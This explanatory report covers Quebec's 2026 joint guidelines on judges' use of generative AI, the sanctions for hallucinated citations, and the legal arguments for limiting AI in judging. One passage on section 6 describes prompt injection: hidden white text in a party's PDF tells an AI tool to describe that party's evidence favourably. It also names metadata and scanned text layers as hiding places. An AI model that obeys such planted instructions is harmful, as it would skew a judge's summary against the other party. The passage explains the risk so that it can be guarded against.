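# Quebec's 2026 guidelines on judges' use of generative AI

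## Quebec's courts and the arrival of generative AI

On 4 September 2026, Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts published joint guidelines on how their judges may use generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or sound from statistical patterns learned from training data. Four chief judges signed the guidelines, which are dated 31 August 2026. The guidelines' central claim is that judging is an exclusively human act. In the accompanying press release, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), the chief judges added that generative AI cannot do the work of judging, even in part.

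The guidelines are recommendations to judges, and they also inform the public about what a judge may do with generative AI. They change nothing for lawyers and litigants, who have had separate instructions from the same courts since 2023.

### The four courts

Canada divides the power to name judges between two levels of government, and the division runs through the middle of Quebec's court system.

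| Court | What it hears | Who appoints its judges | Who handles complaints about them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Court of Appeal | Civil and criminal appeals, mainly from the Superior Court and the Court of Québec | Federal government | Canadian Judicial Council |
| Superior Court | Larger civil claims, divorces, bankruptcies, class actions, jury trials for the gravest crimes, challenges to decisions of public bodies | Federal government | Canadian Judicial Council |
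| Court of Québec | Smaller civil claims (including small claims), most criminal cases, youth cases | Quebec government | Conseil de la magistrature du Québec |
| Municipal courts | Traffic and bylaw offences, municipal tax claims and, in some cities, less serious crimes | Quebec government | Conseil de la magistrature du Québec |

The Canadian Judicial Council, a body of senior judges, issues guidance for federally appointed judges and handles complaints about them. The Canadian Judicial Council (2024) published guidelines on AI in the courts two years before Quebec's joint text. The Superior Court of Quebec relies on these guidelines, and its *Artificial intelligence governance framework* lists them beside the ethical principles that apply to federally appointed judges. The Council has no authority over the Court of Québec or the municipal courts, so its guidance covers a judge hearing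 a divorce in the Montreal courthouse but not one hearing a small claim in the same building.

That gap matters because most people who face a judge in Quebec probably do so over a traffic ticket, a small claim or an ordinary criminal charge, before a provincially appointed judge. The joint text covers those judges too, so when a case goes from the Court of Québec to the Court of Appeal, the same recommendations apply to the trial judge and to the judges reviewing the decision. No chief judge could have arranged this alone, so the document has four signatories: Geneviève Cotnam for the Court of Appeal, Marie-Anne Paquette for the Superior Court, Henri Richard for the Court of Québec and Nathalie Duchesne for the municipal courts.

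### Generative AI and hallucination

The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* define generative AI as a tool that can produce content from statistical models based on training data. The definition covers large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as well as transcription and machine translation tools that use generative models. The guidelines may therefore apply to a judge who has never used a chatbot. The Canadian Judicial Council had similarly warned in 2024 that some judges "may be employing generative AI without realizing it".

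A large language model builds its answer piece by piece, adding a likely continuation of what comes before. This makes court citations easy to fabricate, because they follow a rigid pattern. In "2025 QCCS 3521", the first number is the year, the letters stand for the Quebec Superior Court, and the last number identifies the judgment. A model trained on thousands of such strings can produce another in perfect form, attach two plausible parties to it, and add a paragraph of reasoning in a judge's style, even if no court ever issued the judgment. A person or another piece of software has to look up the citation to confirm that the judgment exists.

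A hallucination is false output that the software presents as fact. McGill University's *Expert* (2025) defines it as "false or invented information generated by AI tools". The term covers wrong dates, distorted quotations and invented judgments, but courts became familiar with it because of the invented judgments.

In the best-known example, the New York federal judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). One of the fake cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a volume number, a page number and the name of a federal appeals court. *AI in the Courtroom* (Petit, 2025) reports that the lawyers said they had not believed the tool could invent a case.

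### From warnings to sanctions

Quebec's Superior Court issued its first warning on 24 October 2023, four months after the New York ruling. According to *Use Of Generative AI In Court* (Kashdaran, 2025), the court told the legal community and the public to be cautious with legal sources that come from AI tools and to have a human check anything the software generates. The court also told them to take references to case law, statutes and commentary only from sources such as court websites, recognized publishers and established public databases.

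The other three courts followed within ten months. Petit dates the municipal courts' notice to 18 December 2023, the Court of Québec's to 26 January 2024 and the Court of Appeal's to 8 August 2024. The Court of Québec's *Notice to the legal community and the public* expresses concern that language models may be creating legal authorities that then appear in submissions to judges. None of the four courts banned AI. Some other bodies ask for disclosure. The Federal Court requires a declaration when a filed document contains AI-generated content, and the Tribunal administratif du travail (2025), Quebec's labour tribunal, requires a sentence saying so at the top of the document.

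In *Specter Aviation Limited v. Laprade* (2025 QCCS 3521), the defendant, Jean Laprade, aged 74, was penalized for ignoring a warning about the use of AI. The underlying dispute, which did not involve AI, arose because the agreement dividing the assets of an aviation business he was leaving described the wrong aircraft, a mistake worth more than a million dollars to him. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Specter Aviation Limited v. Laprade*, he had the more valuable plane, a Beechcraft 300, brought to Quebec, where it was under seizure at Sherbrooke airport from 2019. An arbitral tribunal in Paris ruled against Laprade in December 2021, and two French courts let the award stand. His opponents then asked the Superior Court to give the award legal force in Quebec.

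At that stage a Quebec court cannot reconsider whether the arbitrators were right and can refuse only on a few grounds, such as a lack of jurisdiction or an unfair procedure. Laprade had lost his lawyers shortly before the hearing and wrote his own opposition, using what he described as all the strength possible from AI. The other side's lawyers checked his references and gave the judge a table of eight problems, including nonexistent quotations, decisions that no court had rendered and conclusions that did not match the source. Laprade did not deny that the software might have hallucinated some of this material.

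Justice Luc Morin ordered Laprade to pay 5,000 dollars under article 342 of Quebec's Code of Civil Procedure, which lets a court punish a "substantial breach" in the conduct of a case by making one party pay another. Morin accepted that Laprade had been trying to defend himself as best he could, but did not excuse him, because filing a document in court is a solemn act and citing invented authorities is a serious breach whether the person meant to deceive or was careless. According to a report carried by the radio station CKOM, Morin wrote that Laprade must "bear alone all the opprobrium" for the hallucinated quotations. The judge declined to condemn the technology itself. On Petit's reading, Morin thought courts should welcome a tool that widens access to justice, and put controls on it.

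Gowling WLG's *Specter Aviation Limited v. Laprade* (2025) describes the ruling as Quebec's first sanction for misuse of AI in litigation. (Gowling and other law firms date the ruling to 1 October 2025; the report on CKOM's site gives late September.) The sum was small compared with the 2.6 million dollars that Laprade and his company had to pay under the award, but large compared with earlier Canadian orders over AI errors. Petit lists amounts of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 dollars, and notes that those mostly compensated someone for wasted time, whereas Morin meant to deter. The four courts have since applied the same principle to their own judges, telling them in the guidelines that no error can be blamed on the tool.

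Fictitious citations continued to reach the courts after Laprade's case. On 11 August 2026, the Court of Appeal ordered a man to pay his ex-wife $1,000 after he cited four decisions that did not exist, two of them supposedly from the Supreme Court of Canada. He was representing himself in a dispute over the division of assets after their divorce. The Canadian Press' *Quebec man ordered to pay $1,000* (2026) reports that a lawyer had already told him the decisions were fictitious, but he filed his arguments without removing them. This makes his case worse than Laprade's, although the amount was a fifth of what Laprade paid.

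Lawyers make the same mistake. In *Zhang v. Chen*, a 2024 British Columbia case, a lawyer submitted two citations that ChatGPT had fabricated (University of Alberta, *Selected Canadian Legal Decisions and Directives Regarding Generative AI*, 2025).

### How many cases there are

By 4 November 2026, 284 Canadian decisions had noted a faulty use of AI, 37 of them in Quebec, according to *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (Vernier, 2026) in the Quebec legal newspaper Droit-inc. The decisions came from 65 courts and tribunals, and 230 of them involved a citation to a case that did not exist. Eleven of the Quebec decisions led to a severe sanction, 14 to a warning and 12 to no recorded sanction. Some of the Quebec decisions may come from administrative tribunals, which are outside the four courts.

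The count comes from Courtready, a company that offers practical tools and courses to people navigating the courts but does not sell legal representation. One of its tools, CaseCheck, helps users verify citations, so the company has an interest in the problem looking large. But its database is open to anyone, and Courtready (2026) explained its method when it released an earlier, narrower count in March. Its staff manually searched CanLII, a free online collection of Canadian judgments, for phrases that judges use when they cannot find an authority and for explicit discussion of AI in the proceedings. They found 111 decisions from January 2024 to 10 March 2026 that together involved at least 211 non-existent cases.

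That method can undercount because it misses fake citations that nobody noticed, decisions that CanLII did not publish and decisions with unexpected wording. It can also overcount because a non-existent case is not proof of AI. The court found or presumed that AI was the source in 82 of the 111 decisions and did not settle the point in the other 29. Courtready published this breakdown for the March count only, and the 284 decisions form a wider category that includes faults other than invented cases. The company also did not state whether its search terms included French ones. If they did not, the figure of 37 for Quebec is too low, because judges there write mostly in French.

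The yearly figures show a clear rise. Vernier gives 8 decisions for 2024, 104 for 2025 and 146 for 2026 up to 24 September. Within 2026, the rise looks steadier than Vernier's headline, which describes the counter as running wild. The number of decisions with invented cases went from 111 on 10 March to 215 on 24 September, or between three and four a week, and then to 230 on 4 November, or between two and three a week. The recent slowdown may reflect the time rulings take to reach the database. More vigilant judges would also push the numbers up even if litigants behaved no worse, and nobody has a figure for how many filings contain AI-written text.

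People without lawyers accounted for 78% of the decisions in Courtready's March count, and for 83% in the figures published in November by Lexum, the company that develops the CanLII platform. Vernier also reports that Chief Justice Paquette observed in August 2026 that self-represented litigants now file better-written documents with more fictitious references, which the courts have to check one by one. This adds work for judges and their staff, and is one reason a judge might want software to help with the checking.

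The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) traces part of the urgency behind rules for judges to a March 2026 newspaper report that a judge had cited nonexistent case law in a decision.

### Timeline, 2023 to October 2026

- 22 June 2023: In New York, Judge Castel sanctions two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*.
- 24 October 2023: Quebec's Superior Court warns litigants about AI-generated authorities. The other three courts do the same by 8 August 2024.
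- September 2024: The Canadian Judicial Council publishes its first AI guidelines.
- 1 October 2025: Justice Morin orders Laprade to pay 5,000 dollars.
- 28 October 2025: Millán (2025), in *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project*, reports that the Superior Court has approved a trial of AI tools by some 20 judges.
- March 2026: La Presse reports on the judge's decision containing non-existent case law.
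- 22 April 2026: The Superior Court annuls an arbitrator's award that rested on hallucinated sources, a ruling that Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux (2026), in *When AI Hallucinates the Law*, analyse.
- 11 August 2026: The Court of Appeal orders the self-represented man to pay his ex-wife 1,000 dollars.
- 4 September 2026: The four courts publish their joint guidelines for judges.
- 15 September 2026: In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), Dmitry Shniger, a lawyer, criticizes the text for listing prohibitions without explaining proper use.
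- October 2026: The Canadian Judicial Council issues a new edition of its guidelines.

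## What the guidelines say

The ten-page French text is on the letterhead of the Cour supérieure du Québec. It has a preamble and seven numbered sections, followed by the signatures of the four chief judges and, on the last three pages, a self-assessment grid called Annex A. An English notice from the Court of Québec, *Judges’ Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gives the title as *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Judges*. It is unclear whether a full official translation exists. The Canadian Press translated the main passages into English the day after publication, but the French wording matters because several points depend on a single verb or a trailing clause.

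### Legal status

The chief judges call the guidelines "recommandations" in both the preamble and the Cour supérieure du Québec's press release. A French wire story, L'Écho de Laval's *Les juges en chef émettent des directives strictes aux juges* (2026), calls them "directives", which sounds more like orders. The confusion has some basis in the text, because the verbs are stronger in some provisions than in others.

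| Where | What it concerns | French wording | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preamble | Delegating the decision to AI | "Aucun juge ne peut déléguer" | No judge may |
| 4.1 | Any activity that directly touches the power to decide | "ne devraient pas" | Should not |
| 4.2 | Six listed uses | "ne sont notamment pas recommandés" | Not recommended |
| 4.3 | Four purposes or effects | "ne doit pas être utilisée" | Must not |
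| 5.3 | Five conditions on the acceptable uses | "Conditions impératives" | Mandatory |
| 6 | Giving a tool draft judgments, case notes or protected information | "ne devraient pas" | Should not |
| 6 | Giving a tool unchecked documents from the parties | "ne doivent pas" | Must not |

The whole document, including section 4.3, is advisory. It creates no penalty, puts no one in charge of enforcement and does not require judges to report their use of AI. Any consequence would have to come through an appeal or a complaint.

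But some of the advice restates duties that judges already have. A judge who let software decide a case would be failing to do the job even without the guidelines. Section 6 likewise notes that judges' existing duties of confidentiality and the secrecy of deliberations (the rule that a judge's reasoning on the way to a decision stays confidential) apply in full when they use AI. The "must not" in section 4.3 most likely means that ignoring the recommendation would also breach one of these duties.

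The choice between "should not" and "must not" doesn't reliably reflect how serious a matter is. The guidelines use only "should not" for giving a draft judgment to a commercial chatbot, which plainly threatens the secrecy of deliberations. They use "must not" for passing on a party's document without checking the file, although that rule is closer to a technical precaution.

### Scope and responsibility

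Section 1 mentions only judges, not the lawyers who help them with research, whereas the Superior Court of Quebec's framework for its own AI trial counts both groups as users. The omission probably makes little difference to who is responsible for a mistake, because under section 3 the judge is responsible for the consequences of any use of a generative AI tool.

The chief judges also specify that their limits apply to AI tools, not to a judge's working methods. How careful a judge must be depends on how sensitive the content is and what guarantees the tool offers, not on the form of the information or how the judge collected it. A dictated remark about a witness therefore calls for the same caution as a typed one.

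Section 2 allows generative AI only as a secondary aid. The chief judges write that it does not understand law, exercise judgment or bear responsibility, and that it cannot explain its reasoning in the legal sense. A judge therefore cannot treat it as an authority. They see potential in specialized tools built for courts, provided that the courts expressly authorize them and that they meet recognized institutional standards. No such tool is available, they write, although the Superior Court had approved its trial the year before. The courts may publish a separate list of the tools they use or are evaluating.

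Carolino (2026), in *Quebec courts announce common guidelines for judges’ use of generative AI*, says one of the courts' aims is to address the lack of a secure tool. In the French press release, the courts mention this lack only as a reason rules are especially necessary, and they do not promise to provide a tool.

Section 3 makes the judge fully responsible for the legal reasoning, the content of the decision, the accuracy of facts, references and quotations, and the consequences of using AI. The duty to get references right covers the kind of error La Presse reported in March 2026.

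### The uses that the courts discourage

Section 4 sets out the general principle that judges should not use generative AI for any activity directly related to exercising their power to decide. Section 4.2 gives six examples.

- Substantive legal reasoning.
- Analysis and characterization of the facts. To characterize a fact is to give it a legal label, for instance by treating a late delivery as a breach of contract.
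- Assessment of evidence and credibility.
- Determination of the outcome of a dispute.
- Drafting, in whole or in part, the passages of a decision that analyse, justify or order something. This includes legal analysis, evaluating credibility, weighing the relevant factors and steering the outcome.
- Seeking information or analysis from outside the case that could influence the decision, when the parties have had no chance to debate it.

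The sixth use is the easiest to make by mistake, because the question can seem harmless. A judge hearing a dispute over a leaking roof might ask a chatbot how long that type of roof normally lasts. The answer could decide whether the roofer pays. This would be a problem even if the answer were correct, because neither the roofer nor the owner would know about it and so could not contest it.

Section 4.3 draws what the chief judges call a clear line. AI "must not be used" if the purpose or effect is to do any of four things:

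- determine the legal outcome;
- evaluate credibility or interpret disputed facts;
- interpret the relevance of facts;
- formulate the reasons for a decision.

A judge can go against section 4.3 without meaning to, because the effect of the use is enough. This would happen if a judge asked for a neutral overview of the testimony and relied on an answer that treated one witness as more believable than another.

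Most of the discouraged uses also fall on the forbidden side of this line, but some may not. Examples are questions about legal doctrine that affect neither the outcome nor the written reasons, the characterization of undisputed facts, and outside information that bears on the decision without determining it. The guidelines describe these uses only as "not recommended", but press reports used stronger language. The Canadian Press wrote that AI "cannot be used" for the activities in section 4.2, and Vernier (2026), in *« Juger est un acte exclusivement humain »*, called the advice on outside information an "interdiction" (a ban).

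### The uses that a judge may consider

Section 5.2 gives five kinds of use that a judge could consider.

- Purely linguistic correction, revision, rephrasing or translation of texts that the judge has already written, draft judgments excluded.
- Certain incidental administrative tasks with no link to judicial reasoning.
- A chronology of facts, built from elements that the judge has already identified.
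- A strictly descriptive summary of testimony, a document or a sequence of facts, without assessment, interpretation, normative selection or conclusion.
- Locating information in a closed source, meaning a specific document that the judge gives to the tool, as opposed to an open search of the web. The judge must systematically check the results against the source.

The word "notamment" (in particular) introduces both this list and the list of six discouraged uses, so neither is complete. A judge considering a use on neither list has to apply the general principles, which require that the task be incidental to judging and not compromise any fundamental value of justice or any ethical obligation.

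Press reports have simplified the first kind of use and changed its meaning. According to The Canadian Press, judges may use AI for correcting, revising, rephrasing or translating "text they have already written". Vernier (2026), in *Des balises IA qui disent surtout quoi ne pas faire*, listed the correction of texts as an authorized use. Both descriptions leave out the end of the French item, "étant entendu que ceci ne comprend pas les projets de jugement", which excludes draft judgments. The Canadian Press did report several paragraphs later that judges should not give draft judgments to AI tools, and Vernier's article of 8 September had included the exclusion.

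Under section 5.2, a judge could ask a chatbot to tidy the grammar of a lecture or translate a letter, but not to improve a paragraph of a draft judgment. This is a large exclusion, because draft judgments are probably the texts judges would most like help with. It does not seem to cover judgments the court has already released, but the condition in section 5.3 against identifiable data would probably still keep a judge from pasting in the text with the parties' names.

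A judge may use strictly descriptive AI output as working material, or for the descriptive or background part of a text, after verifying all of it, reworking it, changing it where necessary and taking full responsibility for it. Section 4.2 discourages AI drafting only for the parts of a decision that analyse, justify or order. Together, these provisions seem to let a judge start the factual background of a judgment from an AI summary, but forbid the judge to check the spelling of the finished background with the same software. This difference follows from the secrecy of deliberations, because a draft judgment discloses something about the judge's thinking, while a summary of a document need not.

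### Descriptive and normative selection

Any summary leaves things out, so the chief judges distinguish two kinds of selection in section 5. Descriptive selection means restating who said or wrote what, and in what order, in a way the judge can check against the source. Normative selection means determining what is relevant, decisive or credible. An AI tool may help with descriptive selection, but only the judge may carry out normative selection.

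Suppose a witness testifies that a traffic light was red and later, under cross-examination, says she did not see the light. A summary that reports both statements in order and attributes them to her is descriptive, because the judge can confirm each part by listening to the recording. Adding that she contradicted herself on the central issue is a normative selection, because it requires deciding which issue is central. It is harder to say whether software can keep a summary descriptive when it condenses three days of testimony into two pages.

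### Five conditions, and abstention in case of doubt

Even an acceptable use has to meet all five conditions in section 5.3:

- full and continuous human control;
- independent verification of everything the tool generates, by going back, as the case requires, to the judge's notes, the recording, the transcript, the source document or the original decision;
- no confidential or identifiable data;
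- an understanding of the tool's limits;
- the ability to explain the final result and take full responsibility for it.

The verification condition requires judges to return to the original material, which rules out spot checks and asking a second chatbot to confirm the first one's answer. In section 7, the chief judges note that checking can cancel out the apparent gain in efficiency.

The guidelines do not define "identifiable". In ordinary usage the word would cover a witness's name, and probably an address or unusual job title that would let a reader work out who the witness is. Canadian Lawyer reported that the guidelines do not explicitly prohibit judges from entering confidential data. Section 5.3 comes very close to doing so, because it permits any use of AI only if no such data is involved.

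After listing the five conditions, the guidelines recommend that judges abstain from using AI when in doubt ("En cas de doute, l'abstention est recommandée"). Section 6 repeats this rule for judges who are unsure about a tool's privacy settings, and it appears again as the last line of Annex A. Judges therefore need to be confident that the task is acceptable and that all the conditions hold before they use AI, but they do not need a reason to refrain.

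### What a judge may give to a tool

Under Section 6, judges should not give an AI tool draft judgments, notes on an ongoing case or any information that a law or court order protects. A publication ban on a victim's name is a common example of such an order.

As long as the courts provide no institutional tool, each judge must make sure that a tool's settings prevent the company that runs it from using the data to train or improve the system. A judge who cannot tell whether the settings do this should abstain from using the tool. Companies that run chatbots may train later versions on what people type, and a judge is unlikely to be able to retrieve text once it is in a training set.

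The chief judges state that no tool for transcribing or processing recordings has gone through an institutional evaluation, and they recommend against submitting recordings or transcripts to generative AI until one has. This advice limits two of the acceptable uses, because testimony normally reaches a judge as live speech, a recording, a transcript or the judge's own notes, and section 6 advises against entering any of the last three.

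A judge must not give a tool documents from the parties or from third parties without first checking their content, origin and format, because they may contain hidden information or instructions. For example, a party could add a line of white text to a white PDF page, instructing the software to describe that party's evidence as consistent. The judge would not see this line, but the software works from the file's text and not its appearance, so it would process the line together with the judge's request and might follow the instruction. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection.

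Canadian Lawyer pointed out that the guidelines do not explain what counts as an adequate check. Selecting all the text in a file would expose white lettering, but instructions can also be hidden elsewhere, such as in a document's metadata or the text layer behind a scanned page, and many judges will not know to look there. Section 6 ends with a general duty to control the nature, extent and reliability of whatever goes into the tool.

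### Annex A, step by step

Annex A turns these rules into an eight-step grid that judges can work through before using AI. They may use it, adapt it or ignore it. According to an introductory note, the grid is separate from the guidelines, has no normative force ("dépourvu de valeur normative"), and is neither a test nor a condition of compliance.

| Step | Question for the judge | Answer needed to go on |
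| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Nature of the task | Does the task directly or indirectly concern legal reasoning, the assessment of evidence or credibility, the outcome, or the analytical reasons? | No |
| 2. Role of the AI | Is the AI only a secondary aid, and not a source of authority, reasoning or decision? | Yes |
| 3. Content requested | Does the use stay within purely linguistic work, a chronology of facts already identified, a strictly descriptive summary or a search in a closed source? | Yes |
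| 4. No interpretation | Do the judge's instructions to the AI aim at interpreting facts, selecting what is relevant, drawing conclusions, evaluating credibility or consistency, or steering the reasoning? | No |
| 5.1. Data | Do the data include draft judgments, notes on an ongoing case or protected information? | No |
| 5.2. Outside documents | Has the judge checked the content, origin and format of documents from parties or third parties, and shown reasonable vigilance about their plausibility? | Yes |
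| 6. Verification | Can the judge verify all of the output, trace citations and decisive facts to the source, explain how the result served, take full responsibility for it, and set aside any suggestion without giving a reason? | Yes |
| 7. Anchoring and independence | Did the judge form an analysis before consulting the tool, avoid starting the analysis or reasons from AI text (descriptive matter excepted), and keep a record of that earlier work? | Yes |
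| 8. Appearance | Would the use withstand an explanation to a colleague, an institutional review and a hypothetical disclosure, without harming public confidence? | Yes |

A judge stops at the first wrong answer. "Uncertain" counts as wrong at every step except the sixth, which does not offer that option. Reaching the end means only that the judge may consider the use, under strict conditions.

A judge might want a commercial chatbot to summarize a 60-page supply contract that one of the parties has filed. Step 1 is awkward to apply because the contract is evidence, and the grid covers tasks that concern evidence even indirectly, whereas section 4.1 covers only activities that relate directly to the decision. If the judge answers that plainly restating the clauses involves no assessment, steps 2 and 3 cause no trouble, and step 4 depends on the wording of the request. "State what each clause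 requires, in order" would pass, but "Find the clauses that matter for the late delivery" would fail because the software would have to select what is relevant.

At step 5 the judge confirms that no court order protects the contract and checks the file for hidden text. Step 6 requires the judge to compare the summary with the contract, which means reading most or all of the 60 pages. Step 7 deals with cognitive anchoring, the tendency of a first figure or draft to influence a person's later judgment. To guard against it, the judge must have worked out an analysis before opening the chatbot and kept a record of it. The last step, step 8, concerns public confidence.

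A judge could pass all eight steps of the grid and still not meet the guidelines themselves. Section 5.3 excludes identifiable data, and the contract names the companies and the people who signed it, but no step includes a check for names. Section 6 requires the judge to find out whether the company behind the chatbot will train on the contract, and no step covers that either.

In other places the grid is stricter than the text it accompanies. Step 3 omits the incidental administrative tasks that section 5.2 allows, so a judge who followed the grid strictly could not use AI for them. Step 4 includes consistency among the things a judge should not ask a tool to evaluate, although the word does not appear in section 4. The record of the judge's earlier work also appears only in the annex. These additions are not binding because the annex has no normative force, but a cautious judge who relies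 on the grid will use AI less than the main text permits.

In a comment on step 5.1, the chief judges note that very little material connected with a judge's deliberations falls outside the three protected categories in practice, and that a judge in doubt should treat it as protected. The comment appears only in the optional annex, although it affects how often a judge could use AI on a live case more than most of section 5 does.

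### Training and review

Under Section 7, responsible use requires technological competence, though not specialized expertise. A competent judge understands in general terms what the tools can and cannot do, recognizes the risks of hallucination, bias, factual error and anchoring, and can distinguish technical or linguistic help from judicial reasoning. The judge should also know how a third party's document can distort a tool's answer.

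The courts commit to ensuring that judges receive periodic training, up-to-date information on risks and good practice, and support suited to the tools as they change. The stated aim is to make judges more careful and critical without promoting the adoption of AI ("sans en promouvoir l'adoption"). Canadian Lawyer noted that training accompanies the guidelines but is not a precondition for using the tools. A judge who has attended no course can therefore consider the uses in section 5.2 if they already understand the tool's limits, and nobody else has to confirm that they do.

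The chief judges describe the guidelines as an evolving framework and promise to review them periodically, taking into account changes in the technology, experience within the courts, the possible arrival of secure institutional systems, and best judicial practice in Canada and comparable jurisdictions. Section 7 sets no date for the first review and no schedule for the training.

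## The courts' case for strict limits

In the preamble, the chief judges give several reasons for their limits without separating them. Judges may not delegate decisions, software is not accountable to anyone, its workings are opaque, the courts have no secure tool, and public confidence is at stake. Only some of these reasons depend on the current state of the technology. A secure tool would remove the security objection, but the rule against delegation would still apply even if a program outperformed every judge in Quebec.

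### Delegation

The chief judges apply the rule against delegation to any AI system, "quelle que soit sa sophistication" (however sophisticated it is). The Canadian Judicial Council stated the rule more broadly in the 2024 first edition of its guidelines, which barred judges from delegating decisions to a law clerk, an administrative assistant or a computer program, whatever their capabilities. A good law clerk may know an area of law better than the judge but still cannot decide the case, because nobody appointed the clerk to do it. The clerk's ability is irrelevant, so the rule would still apply to software that became more capable.

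Administrative law, which governs tribunals and officials, has a similar rule, *delegatus non potest delegare*, which says that someone who holds a delegated power may not pass it on. The Toronto law firm Torkin Manes describes the rule as a presumption, with an exception for purely administrative acts, and suggests using it against adjudicators who rely improperly on AI. Better software would not lift this limit, but a legislature might try to, since a statute can override a presumption.

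If the argument is sound, it proves that the judge must make the decision, but it proves much less about who may write the words. In *Cojocaru*, a 2013 case from British Columbia, a trial judge had copied large parts of the plaintiffs' written submissions into his reasons. The province's Court of Appeal ordered a new trial, but the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously disagreed. Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn’t Wrong of Itself* (2013) reproduces the key passages. Chief Justice McLachlin wrote that copying should be discouraged, but that it invalidates a judgment only if it would persuade a reasonable observer that the judge never considered the case with an open mind. She also accepted that appellate judges sometimes borrow paragraphs from a law clerk.

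The chief judges advise against letting AI draft any of the analysis or even correct a draft judgment. The principle that judges must not delegate their decisions does not justify this advice on its own, because if a clerk can draft a paragraph without taking over the decision, software presumably can too. The chief judges' case also depends on the secrecy of deliberations, the risk of cognitive anchoring, and perhaps some relevant difference between a clerk and a chatbot.

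### Answering for the decision

One such difference is that a court can question, discipline or dismiss a clerk. The chief judges write that generative AI is subject to no form of accountability. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses gives the fullest version of this argument in *AI Insider*, from the University of New South Wales in Australia. Under the rule of law, Bennett Moses argues, the person who judges could in principle be put on trial too. A legislature can declare that an AI system is subject to the law, but jailing it would mean nothing. There would therefore be a problem with the process even if the machine's decisions looked perfect.

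One could reply that a judge who signs an AI-written judgment is still accountable for it. Section 3 of the guidelines already makes judges responsible for everything in their decisions, so perhaps a signature is enough. Besides, judges rarely face personal consequences for a wrong ruling, since Canadian law shields them from lawsuits over their decisions.

But answering for a decision also means being able to explain it. A reader commenting on Slaw's article quotes *Crinion v. IG Markets*, an English appeal about a judge who had pasted one side's arguments into the judgment. In that case, Sir Stephen Sedley said the main function of a reasoned judgment was arguably to tell the losing party why they lost. A judge who adopted a chatbot's conclusion without working through it could accept the blame for it, but could explain it only by repeating the chatbot's text. On this view, accountability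 requires judges to do the reasoning themselves, though they may use software for tasks whose results they can check and explain.

The chief judges also make claims about what AI is. They write that AI systems simulate certain forms of human reasoning only in appearance, that no algorithm can fully reproduce the nature of judging, and that generative AI has "ni jugement ni conscience". The French word *conscience* can mean either conscience or consciousness. The Canadian Press report on CFJC Today uses "conscience", which makes the line a remark about morality. If the word means "consciousness", the line is a claim about machine minds that no court is in a position to settle.

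The claim that machines do not really reason is a poor foundation for a lasting rule, because it would become harder to defend with each better model. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* assumes that AI can now do competent legal analysis and asks what a judge is for. If the courts answered that judges really reason and machines do not, a litigant could fairly ask why simulated reasoning that reaches the right result is worse than real reasoning that reaches the wrong one.

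The chief judges could drop the sentence about simulation and still argue that a judge must answer for the decision. Even if a program understood a custody dispute better than any judge in Montreal, it would hold no office and have sworn no oath, and nobody could remove it for misconduct. The parents would still be entitled to a decision from someone who had worked through their case and could be held accountable for the result.

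### Opacity

According to the preamble, the workings of these tools remain largely opaque, and this opacity "à elle seule" (by itself) justifies a cautious approach. An opinion piece in The Nation (2026) argues more harshly that because AI justice is a proprietary product, nobody can expose its reasoning, analyse it or argue against it on appeal.

Much of this is also true of judges. The law keeps their deliberations secret, and few could say exactly why they found one witness honest and another not. Juries, as David Cheifetz pointed out in the discussion below Slaw's article, leave almost no explanation of their decisions. An appeal court can't see a trial judge's thoughts, so it reads the written reasons and, under *Cojocaru*, presumes that the judge did the job honestly unless someone brings cogent evidence to the contrary. If hidden reasoning alone were enough to disqualify a decision-maker,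 it would also disqualify human judges and juries.

The main difference between a judge and a chatbot is accountability. Both can give reasons, and nothing strictly guarantees that those reasons describe how either one reached its answer. But a judge has sworn to decide impartially, signs the reasons and can face a complaint if they were a sham. The Supreme Court tied its presumption to that oath.

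Opacity poses a distinct risk when many judges use the same software. One judge's hidden bias affects only that judge's cases, and appeal judges may not share it. If the Superior Court's roughly 200 judges all used one model, an undetected bias could affect cases across the whole court, and the company behind the model could change it between a hearing and a judgment without anyone in the courthouse noticing.

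That is enough to justify caution, which is all the chief judges claim. It doesn't explain why they allow some uses and advise against others. The software is as opaque when a judge uses it to translate a letter or build a chronology, which they allow, as when a judge uses it to assess credibility, which they advise against. Translation is more tolerable because the judge can compare the result with the original. Opacity therefore supports a limit mainly where nobody can check the output, and only until someone finds a reliable way to inspect how the software produced it.

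### The right to an independent tribunal

Three days after the guidelines came out, the Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee gave the courts' position a constitutional basis in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026). Lee starts from section 11(d) of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which entitles people accused of an offence to a fair and public hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. In court that tribunal is the judge, and independence means that no government, legislature, party to the case or other outsider steers the decision. Lee finds it strange to involve AI where this guarantee applies when even its designers cannot see how it reasons.

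If Lee is right, the Constitution already requires part of what the chief judges only recommend, and an ordinary statute could not authorize a judge to hand a criminal verdict to software. The argument covers only people charged with an offence, so it would not protect a couple getting divorced, or Jean Laprade in his dispute over aircraft. Section 23 of Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms extends a similar guarantee to civil cases, but Lee does not use it.

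A chatbot's influence on a judge also doesn't necessarily make the judge less independent. Judges read textbooks and talk to their clerks, and nobody thinks this makes them less independent. Lee would have to show that a chatbot's influence is improper in a way that a textbook's is not. The best argument for this is probably that a private company decides how the model behaves, can change it at any time, and might have an interest in the case.

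Lee also thinks a judgment written with AI assistance would likely fail the *Cojocaru* test. That seems right if the judge signed whatever the software concluded, but doubtful if the judge reached a decision alone and then had software draft the background. The Supreme Court set a high threshold, and it upheld the decision-making process in a case with far more borrowed text.

### The missing secure tool

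The Court of Québec stresses the lack of a secure institutional tool in its English notice. That is a good reason not to paste a sealed affidavit into a commercial chatbot, but it is irrelevant to whether software should assess a witness's credibility, because a secure tool can still make bad inferences.

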